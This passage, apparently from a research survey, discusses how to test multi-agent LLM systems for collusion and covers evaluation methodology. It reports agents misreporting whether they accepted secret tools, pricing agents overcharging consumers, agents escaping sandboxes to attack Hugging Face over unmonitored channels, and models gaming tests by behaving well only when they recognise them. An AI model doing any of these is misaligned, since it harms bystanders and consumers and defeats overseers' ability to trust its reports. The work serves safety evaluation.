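| One patient agent and one simple learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

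The partner most dangerous to consumers may be one that resembles the agent. An unfamiliar algorithm that doesn't respond to the agent's signals keeps prices near the competitive level, even if it is a difficult rival. A test for price collusion should therefore include copies of the evaluated agent. One copy may not be enough, since prices were highest with three sellers.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting wording, only 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. The wording still affected prices with this model, but the agents no longer tended to overcharge under both wordings.

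Garra also tried three remedies. Warning the agents in their instructions reduced overpricing but did not end it. Charging them expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level. The strongest remedy was adding a third seller that set its prices at random, which pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such a seller. Such an erratic partner would benefit the agent's customers even though it would be a nuisance to the agent.

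Sellers can be victims too. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. When the agents' instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often, each bidder's average profit was 0.6% of the item's value. When the instructions pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments, the average profit was 11.5%, and the increase came out of the seller's revenue.

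### Agents that accept a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, gave language models an explicit opportunity to conspire, which the pricing agents had lacked. In each of two four-player games, they offered a player a private channel to one other player or a stream of secret strategic hints for the pair. They described the tool to the player as secret and unfair to the others. The player could refuse, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

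Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When a neutral description kept the private, exclusive access but left out the words about unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time.

The same pattern appeared in four newer models, with 50 offers per figure.

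| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral description | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

It is debatable how much of this is wrongdoing, because a player may reasonably see an advantage offered by the game's designer as part of the game, like a bonus card. When the offer no longer came from the designer, acceptance of the unfair channel fell from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 0% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the other models that had accepted the channel still accepted it nearly every time. Accepting it under the neutral description is weaker evidence that a model is willing to harm others, because the model has to work out the harm for itself.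 But the neutral description is a more realistic test, since someone who wants an accomplice has no reason to call the plan unfair.

A model may also refuse an unfair tool for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Zeng and Rudzicz offered the models a strategy tool that was available to every player on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it every time, so it apparently distinguished fair offers from unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused it every time. A tester who saw only the refusals of the unfair tools would have given both models the same credit.

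The researchers measured the consequences with four small models of seven or eight billion parameters. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. Once two players shared a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of their private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

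With the private channel, an index of equality that is 1 when all players have the same score fell from 0.741 to 0.595 in Liar's Bar. It fell from 0.937 to 0.670 in Cleanup, a game in which players harvest apples and must clean a shared river to keep them growing. A fall in equality doesn't prove that anyone lost. If four players have 10 points each and two of them rise to 20, the index falls from 1 to 0.83 although nobody is worse off. The scores in Cleanup are better evidence of harm, because the outsiders' totals largely stopped growing once the alliance formed, while its members kept earning. These outsiders were players rather than bystanders, so the result is more about the agents' readiness to gain at others' expense than about harm to people who cannot respond.

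A partner's refusal can also hide an agent's willingness to collude. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its accomplice 97% of the time. Claude refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. A tester who counted only completed alliances would have judged GPT-4.1 almost harmless.

An agent's own account of what it did can't replace records. In a follow-up with the four newer models, agents that had accepted a neutrally described tool were asked to report whether they had done so. They denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the observer could see only their report. Claude Opus 5 never denied it, while Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time the observer couldn't check. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, so its denials aren't necessarily attempts to hide wrongdoing.

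### Planned and enacted collusion

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion inside teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. The agents allocate software tasks, schedule meetings or run a hospital, and a formula scores the team's result. The hospital score includes up to 1,000 points for each patient who completes treatment, minus the hours it takes, so it partly measures what happens to bystanders.

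They define collusion by regret. Let F be the team's score, F* the best score it could reach, s the choices of a group of at least two agents, and r a baseline set of choices for everyone else. The group is Δ-collusive if

F* − F(s, r) ≥ Δ, with Δ > 0.

In practice, the score under normal operation replaces F*. This definition measures damage to the team and doesn't require the group to gain. Taken literally, it also applies to two honest agents that make a damaging mistake.

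Another measure, coalition advantage, is meant to capture the coalition's gain. It uses each agent's regret, which is how much more the agent could have scored by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. Coalition advantage is the average regret among outsiders minus the average among members. If outsiders fall short of their best option by an average of 5 points and members by 2, the advantage is 3. The advantage can rise because members coordinate well, without any loss to outsiders.

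The main experiment gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared them with a team that had only a public channel. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but random variation would make it rise in about half of them even if the channel had no effect. The average increase across all 19 was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect an effect on what the agents did. When the instructions told the pair to maximise their own joint score, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models.

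The experiment did detect an effect on what the agents wrote. Another language model rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion, and the private channel raised the ratings by 0.51 on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71). Some of this increase may reflect innocent coordination. In one message that the paper gives as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells another which task it will take and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from that of secrecy.

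GPT-4.1 mini had a large increase in the first experiment, so Nakamura and colleagues tested it again with 50 random starting points. In that test, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They describe the finding as exploratory because they chose the model for its high first result.

Agents instructed to collude also showed a gap between plans and actions. Agents based on Kimi K2 discussed collusion but passed up better options and gained little, even when they could choose their tasks before everyone else. Their failure provides little reassurance, since a more capable model might carry out the same plan. But a tester who read only the plans would accuse agents that had harmed nobody, so the tester needs records of both plans and actions.

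### Agents as instruments

An agent may harm others because its partner has deceived it. In the meeting scheduler, Nakamura and colleagues had several hostile agents repeat the same false claim, such as that a colleague was away all week. In most of the communication networks they tried, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the team's overall score often changed much less. An honest agent that believes the claim may arrange meetings without the colleague. The colleague loses out, even though the agent gains nothing and the total score hardly changes. A search for low joint welfare could easily miss this harm.

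When each hostile agent spread a lie about a different colleague, the lies changed beliefs less but disrupted the schedule more. Agents that could check with many others, or were only two steps from everyone, often rejected the lies. It can therefore be useful for a tester to vary whether the evaluated agent can check a claim. An agent that could have checked but didn't is at least partly responsible for the failure.

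An agent can also do harm because someone tells it to. In the hospital, some groups were instructed to lower the team's result regardless of their own score. Those that included the agent in charge of shared supplies raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for groups that pursued their own score or had no hostile instructions. They also lowered their own scores, so a definition of collusion that requires the colluders to gain would exclude them, and a monitor that flags suspiciously high rewards would not detect them.

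A partner can also lead an agent to harm the person it represents. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern collusion between language models, describes research in which online platforms and sellers learned, without any agreement between them, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents at consumers' expense. If a shopping agent is being evaluated, its payoff should represent the customer's interests, and a search for its lowest payoff would then find such sellers. If the tester rewards the agent only for completing purchases, the customer becomes a bystander whose losses the search ignores.

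### Definitions based on intent and on harm

*Collusion* has no agreed definition, and the definition an evaluator chooses affects which of these agents fail a test. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) uses the term for agents that secretly coordinate against the rules a system's designer intended and benefit at others' expense. It adds that such cooperation aims to subvert the system's goals, which comes close to requiring intent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that it may be hard to attribute intent to simple systems such as trading algorithms, and that existing law may not cover what they do.

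*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, gives a formal definition that requires neither secrecy nor intent. The players' policies are weakly collusive relative to a baseline set of policies if at least two colluders all do better than in the baseline and every victim does worse. They are strongly collusive if, in addition, both sets of policies are Nash equilibria. Fish and colleagues adopt a broadly similar definition of price collusion, in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without any human having designed them to.

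The case for ignoring intent is strongest in pricing. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices, not the reasoning behind them, harm consumers, and that enforcement against human firms also targets conduct because nobody can verify what executives were thinking. Evidence from GPT-4 agents supports this argument. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, so a tester who searched the plans for a conspiracy would have found very little, even though consumers were overpaying.

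Intent still matters for prediction. If two agents raise prices by accident, a change in the market may end the problem, but agents that are trying to exploit consumers will probably look for another way to do so. Intent also helps distinguish collusion from incompetence, which a definition based only on harm cannot do. Matched experiments can provide some of this information without access to an agent's motives. Keppo and colleagues' agents could find the competitive price and charged more only when patience made a cartel worthwhile, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

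*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* objects to a different part of the formal definition. To say that the colluders do better, a tester must know their payoffs, and it is unclear whether language models have consistent preferences. The paper gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their restricted environments, set up unmonitored channels and used them to coordinate attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident mattered because it harmed Hugging Face, even though the agents weren't obviously better off afterwards.

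The paper therefore requires communication instead of gain. The communication can be indirect and includes observing what others have done. Ideally, it must also cause the harm, so that the agents would have behaved differently without it, but the paper accepts a correlation because events can't always be rerun. A tester with a frozen agent can usually remove the partner's message and repeat the game to see whether the message made a difference, much as replacing the pricing agents' plans did for those plans.

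If every harm that follows from communication counts as collusion, the deceived scheduler and the willing cartel member get the same label, even though the scheduler needs better judgement and the cartel member needs different goals. For evaluation, it seems better to measure the bystander's loss in every case and record separately whether the agent gained and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

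### Whose losses count, and compared with what

Ordinary competition also hurts people. If a third firm enters the two-firm market, each firm's equilibrium output is 3 and the price falls to 3. Each original firm's profit drops from 16 to 9, while consumer surplus rises from 32 to 40.5. A tester who counted every loss to an outsider as harm would have to fail an agent for entering a market and lowering the price.

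The formal definition of collusion doesn't avoid this problem, because what counts as collusion depends on the baseline. Suppose three firms have a cartel in which each sells 2 units at a price of 6 and earns 12. Two of them then raise their output to 2.5. The price falls to 5, the two firms earn 12.5 each and the third earns 10. Relative to the cartel, the two firms are weakly collusive against the third, although they have only partly broken the cartel and consumers are 6.5 better off. Relative to ordinary competition, in which each firm earns 9, the same outputs leave all three firms better off and consumers 16 worse off, so the firms are colluding against consumers.

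Requiring equilibria wouldn't settle the matter, because in a repeated market with sufficiently patient firms, threats to return to ordinary competition can sustain both the original cartel and the version with higher output. The tester has to decide on other grounds which baseline the victims are entitled to. In a market, a natural baseline is competition between independent firms. For the homeowner, it is the job she paid for. In the hospital, it might be the care patients would receive from the same staff without a private channel.

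The baseline also has to separate the agent's contribution from its partner's. Suppose the partner produces nothing and the agent keeps to its usual 4 units. Consumer surplus is then 8, less than half of what it is under the cartel. A search for the lowest consumer surplus would pick this idle partner, much as a search for low joint welfare picks the cook who blocks the door, even though the agent has made no agreement and hasn't cut its output.

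One remedy is to compare the agent with a reference agent that meets the same partner. Let B(x, a) be the bystander's payoff when partner x meets the evaluated agent a, and B(x, r) the payoff when x meets the reference agent r. The harm that the agent adds is

B(x, r) − B(x, a).

If the reference agent always makes 4 units, the evaluated agent adds no harm with the idle partner or the flooder. With the cartel member, the result depends on what that partner does after the reference agent refuses to collude. If the partner goes back to 4 units, consumer surplus with the reference agent is 32 and the added harm is 14. If the partner stays at 3, consumer surplus is 24.5 and the added harm is 6.5. The tester therefore has to let the partner react to the reference agent instead of replaying its moves from the earlier game.

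The reference agent should behave as a law-abiding firm would, even though testers may disagree about the details. An agent that did the most for the bystander would supply enough to drive the price to zero, and every firm that charged anything would appear harmful by comparison. Ordinary competition would fall short by 40 in consumer surplus, and the cartel by 54. With the idle partner, a profit-seeking firm would raise its output to 6, for a consumer surplus of 18. By that standard, the agent that stays at 4 adds a harm of 10 by leaving customers unserved.

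Bystanders can also have opposing interests. Suppose each unit causes pollution that costs the firms' neighbours 10. Consumer surplus minus pollution is then −48 under ordinary competition, −42 with the cartel and −48 with the flooder. The cartel is now the best for bystanders as a group, because it produces the least, but it is still the worst for consumers. A single total would hide this conflict, so testers need to report separate figures for consumers and neighbours.

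## Which worst case bears on which safety claim

Suppose a developer claims that its agent does not join schemes against outsiders, because a search for bad partners found none that could draw the agent into one. The argument from the test to the claim has four premises:

1. The claim is about a disposition of the agent.
2. The adversarial target registers that disposition.
3. The search covered the partners that the claim is about.
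4. The agent behaved in the test as it would in use.

The first premise fails if the good behaviour came from the setting. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the July 2026 incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face. In the model, no agent attacks if one feature of the environment takes a particular value, regardless of traits such as the agent's exposure to detection or the weight it puts on a collective benefit. A test in that environment would clear every agent. An agent may also stay out of a cartel only because it can't work out how to run one, so a more capable version with the same disposition might join.

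The second premise fails if the partner minimises the wrong quantity. Evaluators can check for this with agents whose dispositions they already know. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) recommends using model organisms, which are AI systems deliberately trained to behave in a certain way. A tester could train one agent to join cartels and another to refuse, then see whether the minimised quantity differs between them. In the earlier two-firm market, the agent's lowest payoff would not differ, because both agents earn 0 when the flooder drives the price to zero. With a patient cartel partner, the lowest consumer surplus would be 18 for the agent that joins cartels and higher for the one that refuses.

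A target that fails this check may still be useful for another claim. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents, argues more generally that evaluators have to validate the interpretation and use of a score, not the score itself.

### Claims and their targets

The table matches four common safety claims to adversarial targets.

| Claim about the agent | Adversarial target | Comparison needed to attribute the harm to the agent | What a good score leaves unproved |
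|---|---|---|---|
| It protects its principal (whoever it acts for) | The principal's payoff | The most that any agent could guarantee | That it treats partners fairly or takes good deals |
| It does not waste chances to cooperate | Joint welfare, measured as cooperative regret | The best result any agent could reach with the same partner | That it resists exploitation, or that outsiders don't pay for the cooperation |
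| It does not start or escalate fights | The probability and severity of conflict, with a record of who acted first | The same game without the provocation | That it stands up to threats, or that it does no harm by peaceful means |
| It does not join schemes against outsiders | The bystander's payoff | A law-abiding agent with the same partner | That it protects its principal, or bystanders whose losses nobody recorded |

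An agent that refuses every offer starts no fights, joins no schemes, and may protect its principal quite well, so only the test for wasted cooperation would reveal its flaw. The colluding building firms had the opposite problem. They cooperated perfectly with each other, and only the homeowner's payoff revealed the harm.

The right comparison also depends on the claim. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) compares an agent's effect with what a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances, within a chosen time horizon. This suits claims that an agent is more cooperative than selfishness alone would explain. In a single round of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with a cooperating partner, a self-interested actor would defect and leave the partner with 0, so an agent that cooperates gives the partner 3 more.

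A cartel member would add no harm by the same comparison, because a patient self-interested firm in the two-firm market also keeps to the cartel. But consumers lose 14 compared with ordinary competition, which is another reason to use a law-abiding reference agent in tests for collusion.

### What a failed search supports

Many safety claims are claims that no partner can make the agent do a certain thing. A single partner that succeeds refutes such a claim. A search that finds no such partner supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found one if one existed. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a study of paraphrases that change the output of text models, draws the same distinction. It recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure, and not as evidence of robustness against every possible attack.

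Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate the strength of this support. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of the search succeeds if the agent has the bad disposition, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the agent does not. After n independent runs that all fail, the odds that the agent has the bad disposition are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

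If the odds start even, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed run reduces the odds to 1:9 and a second reduces them to 1:81. If both probabilities are 0.9, the factor is 1 and failed runs don't change the odds, however many there are. This is true of the cook who blocks the kitchen door and of a provocateur that can draw any agent into a fight. A tester who reports only how often attacks succeed gives q₁ or q₀ without the other, so nobody can tell how informative the attacks were.

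A tester can estimate both probabilities with model organisms by running the search on several agents trained to have the bad disposition and several trained not to have it, then counting the successes in each group. The estimates carry over to the evaluated agent only if its weakness is about as easy to find as the model organisms' weaknesses. For example, a search can detect a crude colluder every time and still miss an agent that colludes only when its partner gives the right signal.

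The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true when one learning algorithm is repeated from different starting points. In the chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues, the exploiter probably learned nothing because it never won, and more runs of the same kind would probably have failed for the same reason. Varying the search method is therefore more useful than repeating it.

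Rare failures are very hard to rule out without a search. Kaur considers a test with no failures in 520 independent trials. That result multiplies the odds that the agent fails once in 1,000 trials, rather than once in 2,000, by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. By contrast, 138 trials without a failure are enough to halve the odds that it fails in 1% of trials rather than 0.5%. Tests with randomly chosen partners can therefore support a claim about common failures, but a claim about rare ones requires a search that makes failure much more likely when the weakness exists.

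The exact wording of a claim also affects what a failure shows. One failure in 520 trials refutes the claim that the agent never fails. But it favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about seven, because we would expect about three failures at the lower rate and five at the higher. A developer who says an agent "rarely" fails needs to state a rate and the population of partners it applies to.

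### Good-faith and malicious partners

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' incentives. The partners that reveal these failures also have different incentives, so testing each safety claim requires a different mixture of good faith and malice.

For the claim that an agent protects its principal, malicious partners matter most because attackers can choose their victims. In the earlier trading example, the trusting seller gets 4 from an ordinary buyer and 0 from a spiteful one, while the deposit-taking seller gets 3 and 2. If a fraction r of buyers is spiteful, the trusting seller earns 4(1 − r) on average and the deposit-taking seller earns 3 − r, so trust is better as long as fewer than a third of buyers are spiteful. This calculation treats r as fixed, but if spiteful buyers learn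 which seller ships on trust and go there, that seller will meet far more of them than their share of the market would predict.

Testing the claim that an agent doesn't waste chances to cooperate requires partners that meet a competence bound, which a security claim does not need. These partners can still be awkward, for example because they divide the work unusually or have a different idea of fairness.

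A tester needs peaceful partners to find out whether an agent starts fights, because any attack it makes while under attack is provoked. To find out whether the agent escalates fights, the tester needs partners that provoke it to varying degrees. The entrapment objection applies to the strongest provocations, so the agent's responses to weaker ones are better evidence of its disposition.

Testing for schemes against outsiders requires a partner that helps the agent and harms someone else. The GPT-4 pricing agents showed that the partner need not intend harm, so a test should include well-meaning partners as well as deliberate conspirators.

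### What three current tests score

The best-known recent tests of cooperation between language-model agents are the Concordia contest, *GT-HARMBENCH* and *CoopEval*. None of them searches for the worst partner.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams could change only the surrounding program, which handled tasks such as memory and planning. The agents played in five kinds of simulated situation, such as friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit and workers deciding whether to strike. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the evaluated agent made up most of the group and met a few outsiders, which can show whether the agent's cooperation survives the arrival of uncooperative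 players. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority in a group of others, which can show whether it can adapt to the group's conventions.

The average score, based on the share of participants who cooperated, was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The designers wrote most of the partners by hand, added some of the best submissions, and included some uncooperative groups in the final round. These groups made the test harder, but the designers did not select them for minimising the score or any player's payoff. Several teams found that their agents did much worse in the final round than in the development scenarios, which suggests that even a varied list of known partners is easy to overfit.

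This score bears on the claim about wasted cooperation if the designers classified the strategies correctly. It provides little evidence about the other claims. If an agent justifiably stops cooperating with an exploiter, this counts as a failure under a score based only on cooperative play.

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben and colleagues found that models maximised the sum of payoffs 61% of the time on average. The figure was 47% in Prisoner's Dilemmas, 80% in coordination problems and 100% where the players had no conflict. In the main results, each model played with a copy of itself. Pairing different models lowered the average by 6 points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

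Each model in this benchmark chooses once, without seeing what its partner does, so an adversarial partner could change the result but not the model's choice. A tester can therefore work out the worst partner from the payoffs afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent that cooperates with probability p has a shortfall of p. If the benchmark scores are read as probabilities of cooperating, Claude 4.5 Opus has a shortfall of 0.98 and Grok 4.1 Fast has one of 0.02, so the model with the best welfare score is also the easiest to exploit. A buyer who wants an agent to negotiate with strangers needs to see both the welfare score and the shortfall.

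*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rules and institutions can make selfish models cooperate. Six models played four social dilemmas in every possible combination, with instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers compared single games with four arrangements: repeated play, play with changing partners whose past behaviour is visible, a mediator that players can delegate their choice to, and contracts under which players pay each other for particular actions. The table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulated process in which models that earned more became more common.

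| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, two versions | 0.32 and 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The selection process comes closest to an adversarial search because it favours partners that earn the most for themselves, but it doesn't select for harm to the evaluated model. With a mediator, contracts or repeated play, selfish selection produced nearly full cooperation. This is good evidence that these arrangements can withstand selfish partners, but it provides no evidence about spiteful ones.

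*CoopEval* ranks the models by their own payoffs, which can penalise cooperation. In the single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas, while the other models nearly always defected. It averaged −0.13, the lowest score, because the others took advantage of it. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A high score shows that a model does well for itself among these partners, which is relevant to whether it protects its principal, but doesn't show that it is good for the others. Because the models are told to maximise points, the test is also more a measure of whether they recognise when cooperation is in their interest than of whether they tend to cooperate without being given a goal.

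### Testing properties instead of outcomes

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that simulated dilemmas are the wrong basis for evaluating cooperation. Simple games are unlike real situations, but complex games make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models respond to wording that is irrelevant to the incentives, and their training data probably included the famous games. A model that pursues its goals incompetently may cooperate by accident, which could give false reassurance about later models. Models may also recognise an artificial dilemma as a test.

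*GT-HARMBENCH* strongly supports the complaint about wording. Pairs of models cooperated in 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas presented as stories, but when given only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium action, defection, 91% of the time. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories also made several models less cooperative, and cooperation fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family. The complaint about competence is now weaker, because the models in *CoopEval* mostly justified their choices by self-interest and the logic of equilibrium.

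Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into properties that evaluators can test one at a time. Researchers would study how each property affects the results of interactions, and separately measure how strongly an agent has it. The initial list contains 27 properties, including spite, keeping commitments at a cost, punishing those who wrong third parties, and exploitability. Testing a property through many different tasks makes it easier to separate the property from any one task's wording, and some of these tasks may be harder to recognise as tests. Whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent, so the list doesn't label properties as desirable or undesirable.

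Some evidence suggests that measured dispositions help predict behaviour elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which questions 12 models would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks. When they left a benchmark out of the predictor's training data, adding information about dispositions improved accuracy on that benchmark by 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain was negligible on benchmarks included in the training data. Each model answered the questions alone, so the effect might be larger or smaller in social settings.

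The main objection is that agents can be safe individually but form an unsafe system. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that this can happen even when two agents are each safe on every input. In the two-firm market, an agent might price competitively with every partner except one that responds to its signals. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that an agent that would not deceive anyone on its own may become part of a coalition that does. A later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, accommodates this objection by adding interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. But to test these, evaluators again have to choose partners.

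A model's properties can depend on context as much as its behaviour in games does. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how much consideration five models appeared to show for other AI agents. In one setting, a model could give up its place in a queue for computing time so that another agent could finish its work. Grok 4.3 had the second-lowest score overall but the highest in two of the seven settings. Within a single setting, one model's score varied by up to 75 percentage points depending on which model it was dealing with, so a single figure for "consideration" would hide most of the variation.

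Even a stable property may support opposite conclusions about safety. Cassel and colleagues note that consideration for other agents could prevent conflict, but could also lead a monitoring agent to protect the agent it is supposed to watch. They cite METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, whose investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had joined it from "a general inclination to help their peers". It is unclear whether this inclination came from consideration for the peers' welfare. A measure of helpfulness among agents could therefore support a safety claim only if a bystander's payoff were reported with it.

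Tilli acknowledges that the approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties, and suggests using simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. If a property test suggests that an agent will not join a cartel, evaluators can try to refute that prediction by searching for an adversarial partner that draws the agent into one.

### Agents that recognise tests

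The last premise, that the agent behaved as it would in use, fails if the agent recognises the test and changes its behaviour. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) analyse this with a simple game in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 tasks if it produces no insecure code in the tests. The assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, which here means that it prefers to produce insecure code once deployed.

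If a misaligned assistant produced insecure code in a random 1% of cases, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After a clean result, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. A strategic assistant that can recognise every test passes them all and misbehaves afterwards, so a clean result provides no evidence about its disposition.

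Suppose instead that the assistant is strategic but can't tell tests from real tasks. It must use the same probability p of misbehaving in both, and it gains 1 for each real task in which it misbehaves and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is largest at p = 1/1,001. It then has about a 37% chance of passing and would misbehave in about 10 real tasks. Realistic tests thus catch most such assistants and limit the damage from the rest.

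A small number of giveaways can undo this. Suppose a fraction Q of real tasks contain a clear sign that they are real, and no test contains a sign that it is real or that it is a test. The assistant can then behave well unless it sees the sign. Misbehaving a little in other tasks too would increase its gain only if Q were below 1/1,001. If 1% of real tasks contain the sign, a misaligned assistant does best by passing every test and misbehaving only in the roughly 100 real tasks that contain it, and adding more tests would not change this.

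Kovařík and colleagues also consider harm that the evaluator can't recognise, which a misaligned assistant would always choose over good behaviour. Multi-agent tests create this opportunity when nobody records a bystander's payoff, even if every test is perfectly realistic.

An adversarial partner may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being evaluated, because the worst partner that a search finds can behave in ways that no real partner would. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect evaluations, notes that this recognition can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Even a bad result with a bizarre partner may therefore not reflect how the model behaves in use, so a single failure that would otherwise be decisive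 becomes weaker evidence.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it recognises a test. Cobben and colleagues used another model to look for signs of test recognition in reasoning from *GT-HARMBENCH* and found them in 0.34% of samples. This low rate doesn't show that recognition was rare, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

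Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence. Raising or lowering models' awareness of tests has changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change vary among models. But inserting or removing statements of awareness in the written reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other research found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

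Some people think that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or that researchers will detect scheming by examining a model's internals. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both are predictions about future methods, and that a capable model might learn to mislead the tools used to inspect it. Others think that testing is bound to fail with superintelligent systems and so creates a false sense of safety, but Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

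In the meantime, a tester can present the same partner in settings that look more and less like tests and compare the agent's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the tester should narrow the claim. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit of this kind, which produces a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, a tester might conclude only that an agent refused to collude in settings the agent could probably identify as tests.

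### Reporting several targets

An evaluator who has tested all four claims can report the four results separately, combine them in a weighted sum, or set a minimum standard for each. Suppose the results run from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and two agents score as follows.

| Agent | Protects its principal | Uses chances to cooperate | Avoids fights | Refuses schemes against outsiders | Average |
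|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Second | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

With equal weights, the first agent ranks higher even though it joins most of the schemes it meets. The second ranks higher if the last claim has a weight above 5/16 and the other three share the rest equally. Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization needs weights for training, but an evaluator who publishes only a weighted total hides the choice of weights that decided the ranking.

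A weighted sum of worst cases may also describe a situation that no partner can cause. In the renovation example, the agent's lowest payoff is 1, with the grabber, and the homeowner's is −12, with the colluder. These add up to −11, but the lowest total any one partner can cause is −7, with the colluder, because the agent does well when the homeowner suffers. An evaluator who wants a combined worst case has to search for the partner that minimises the weighted sum of the payoffs.

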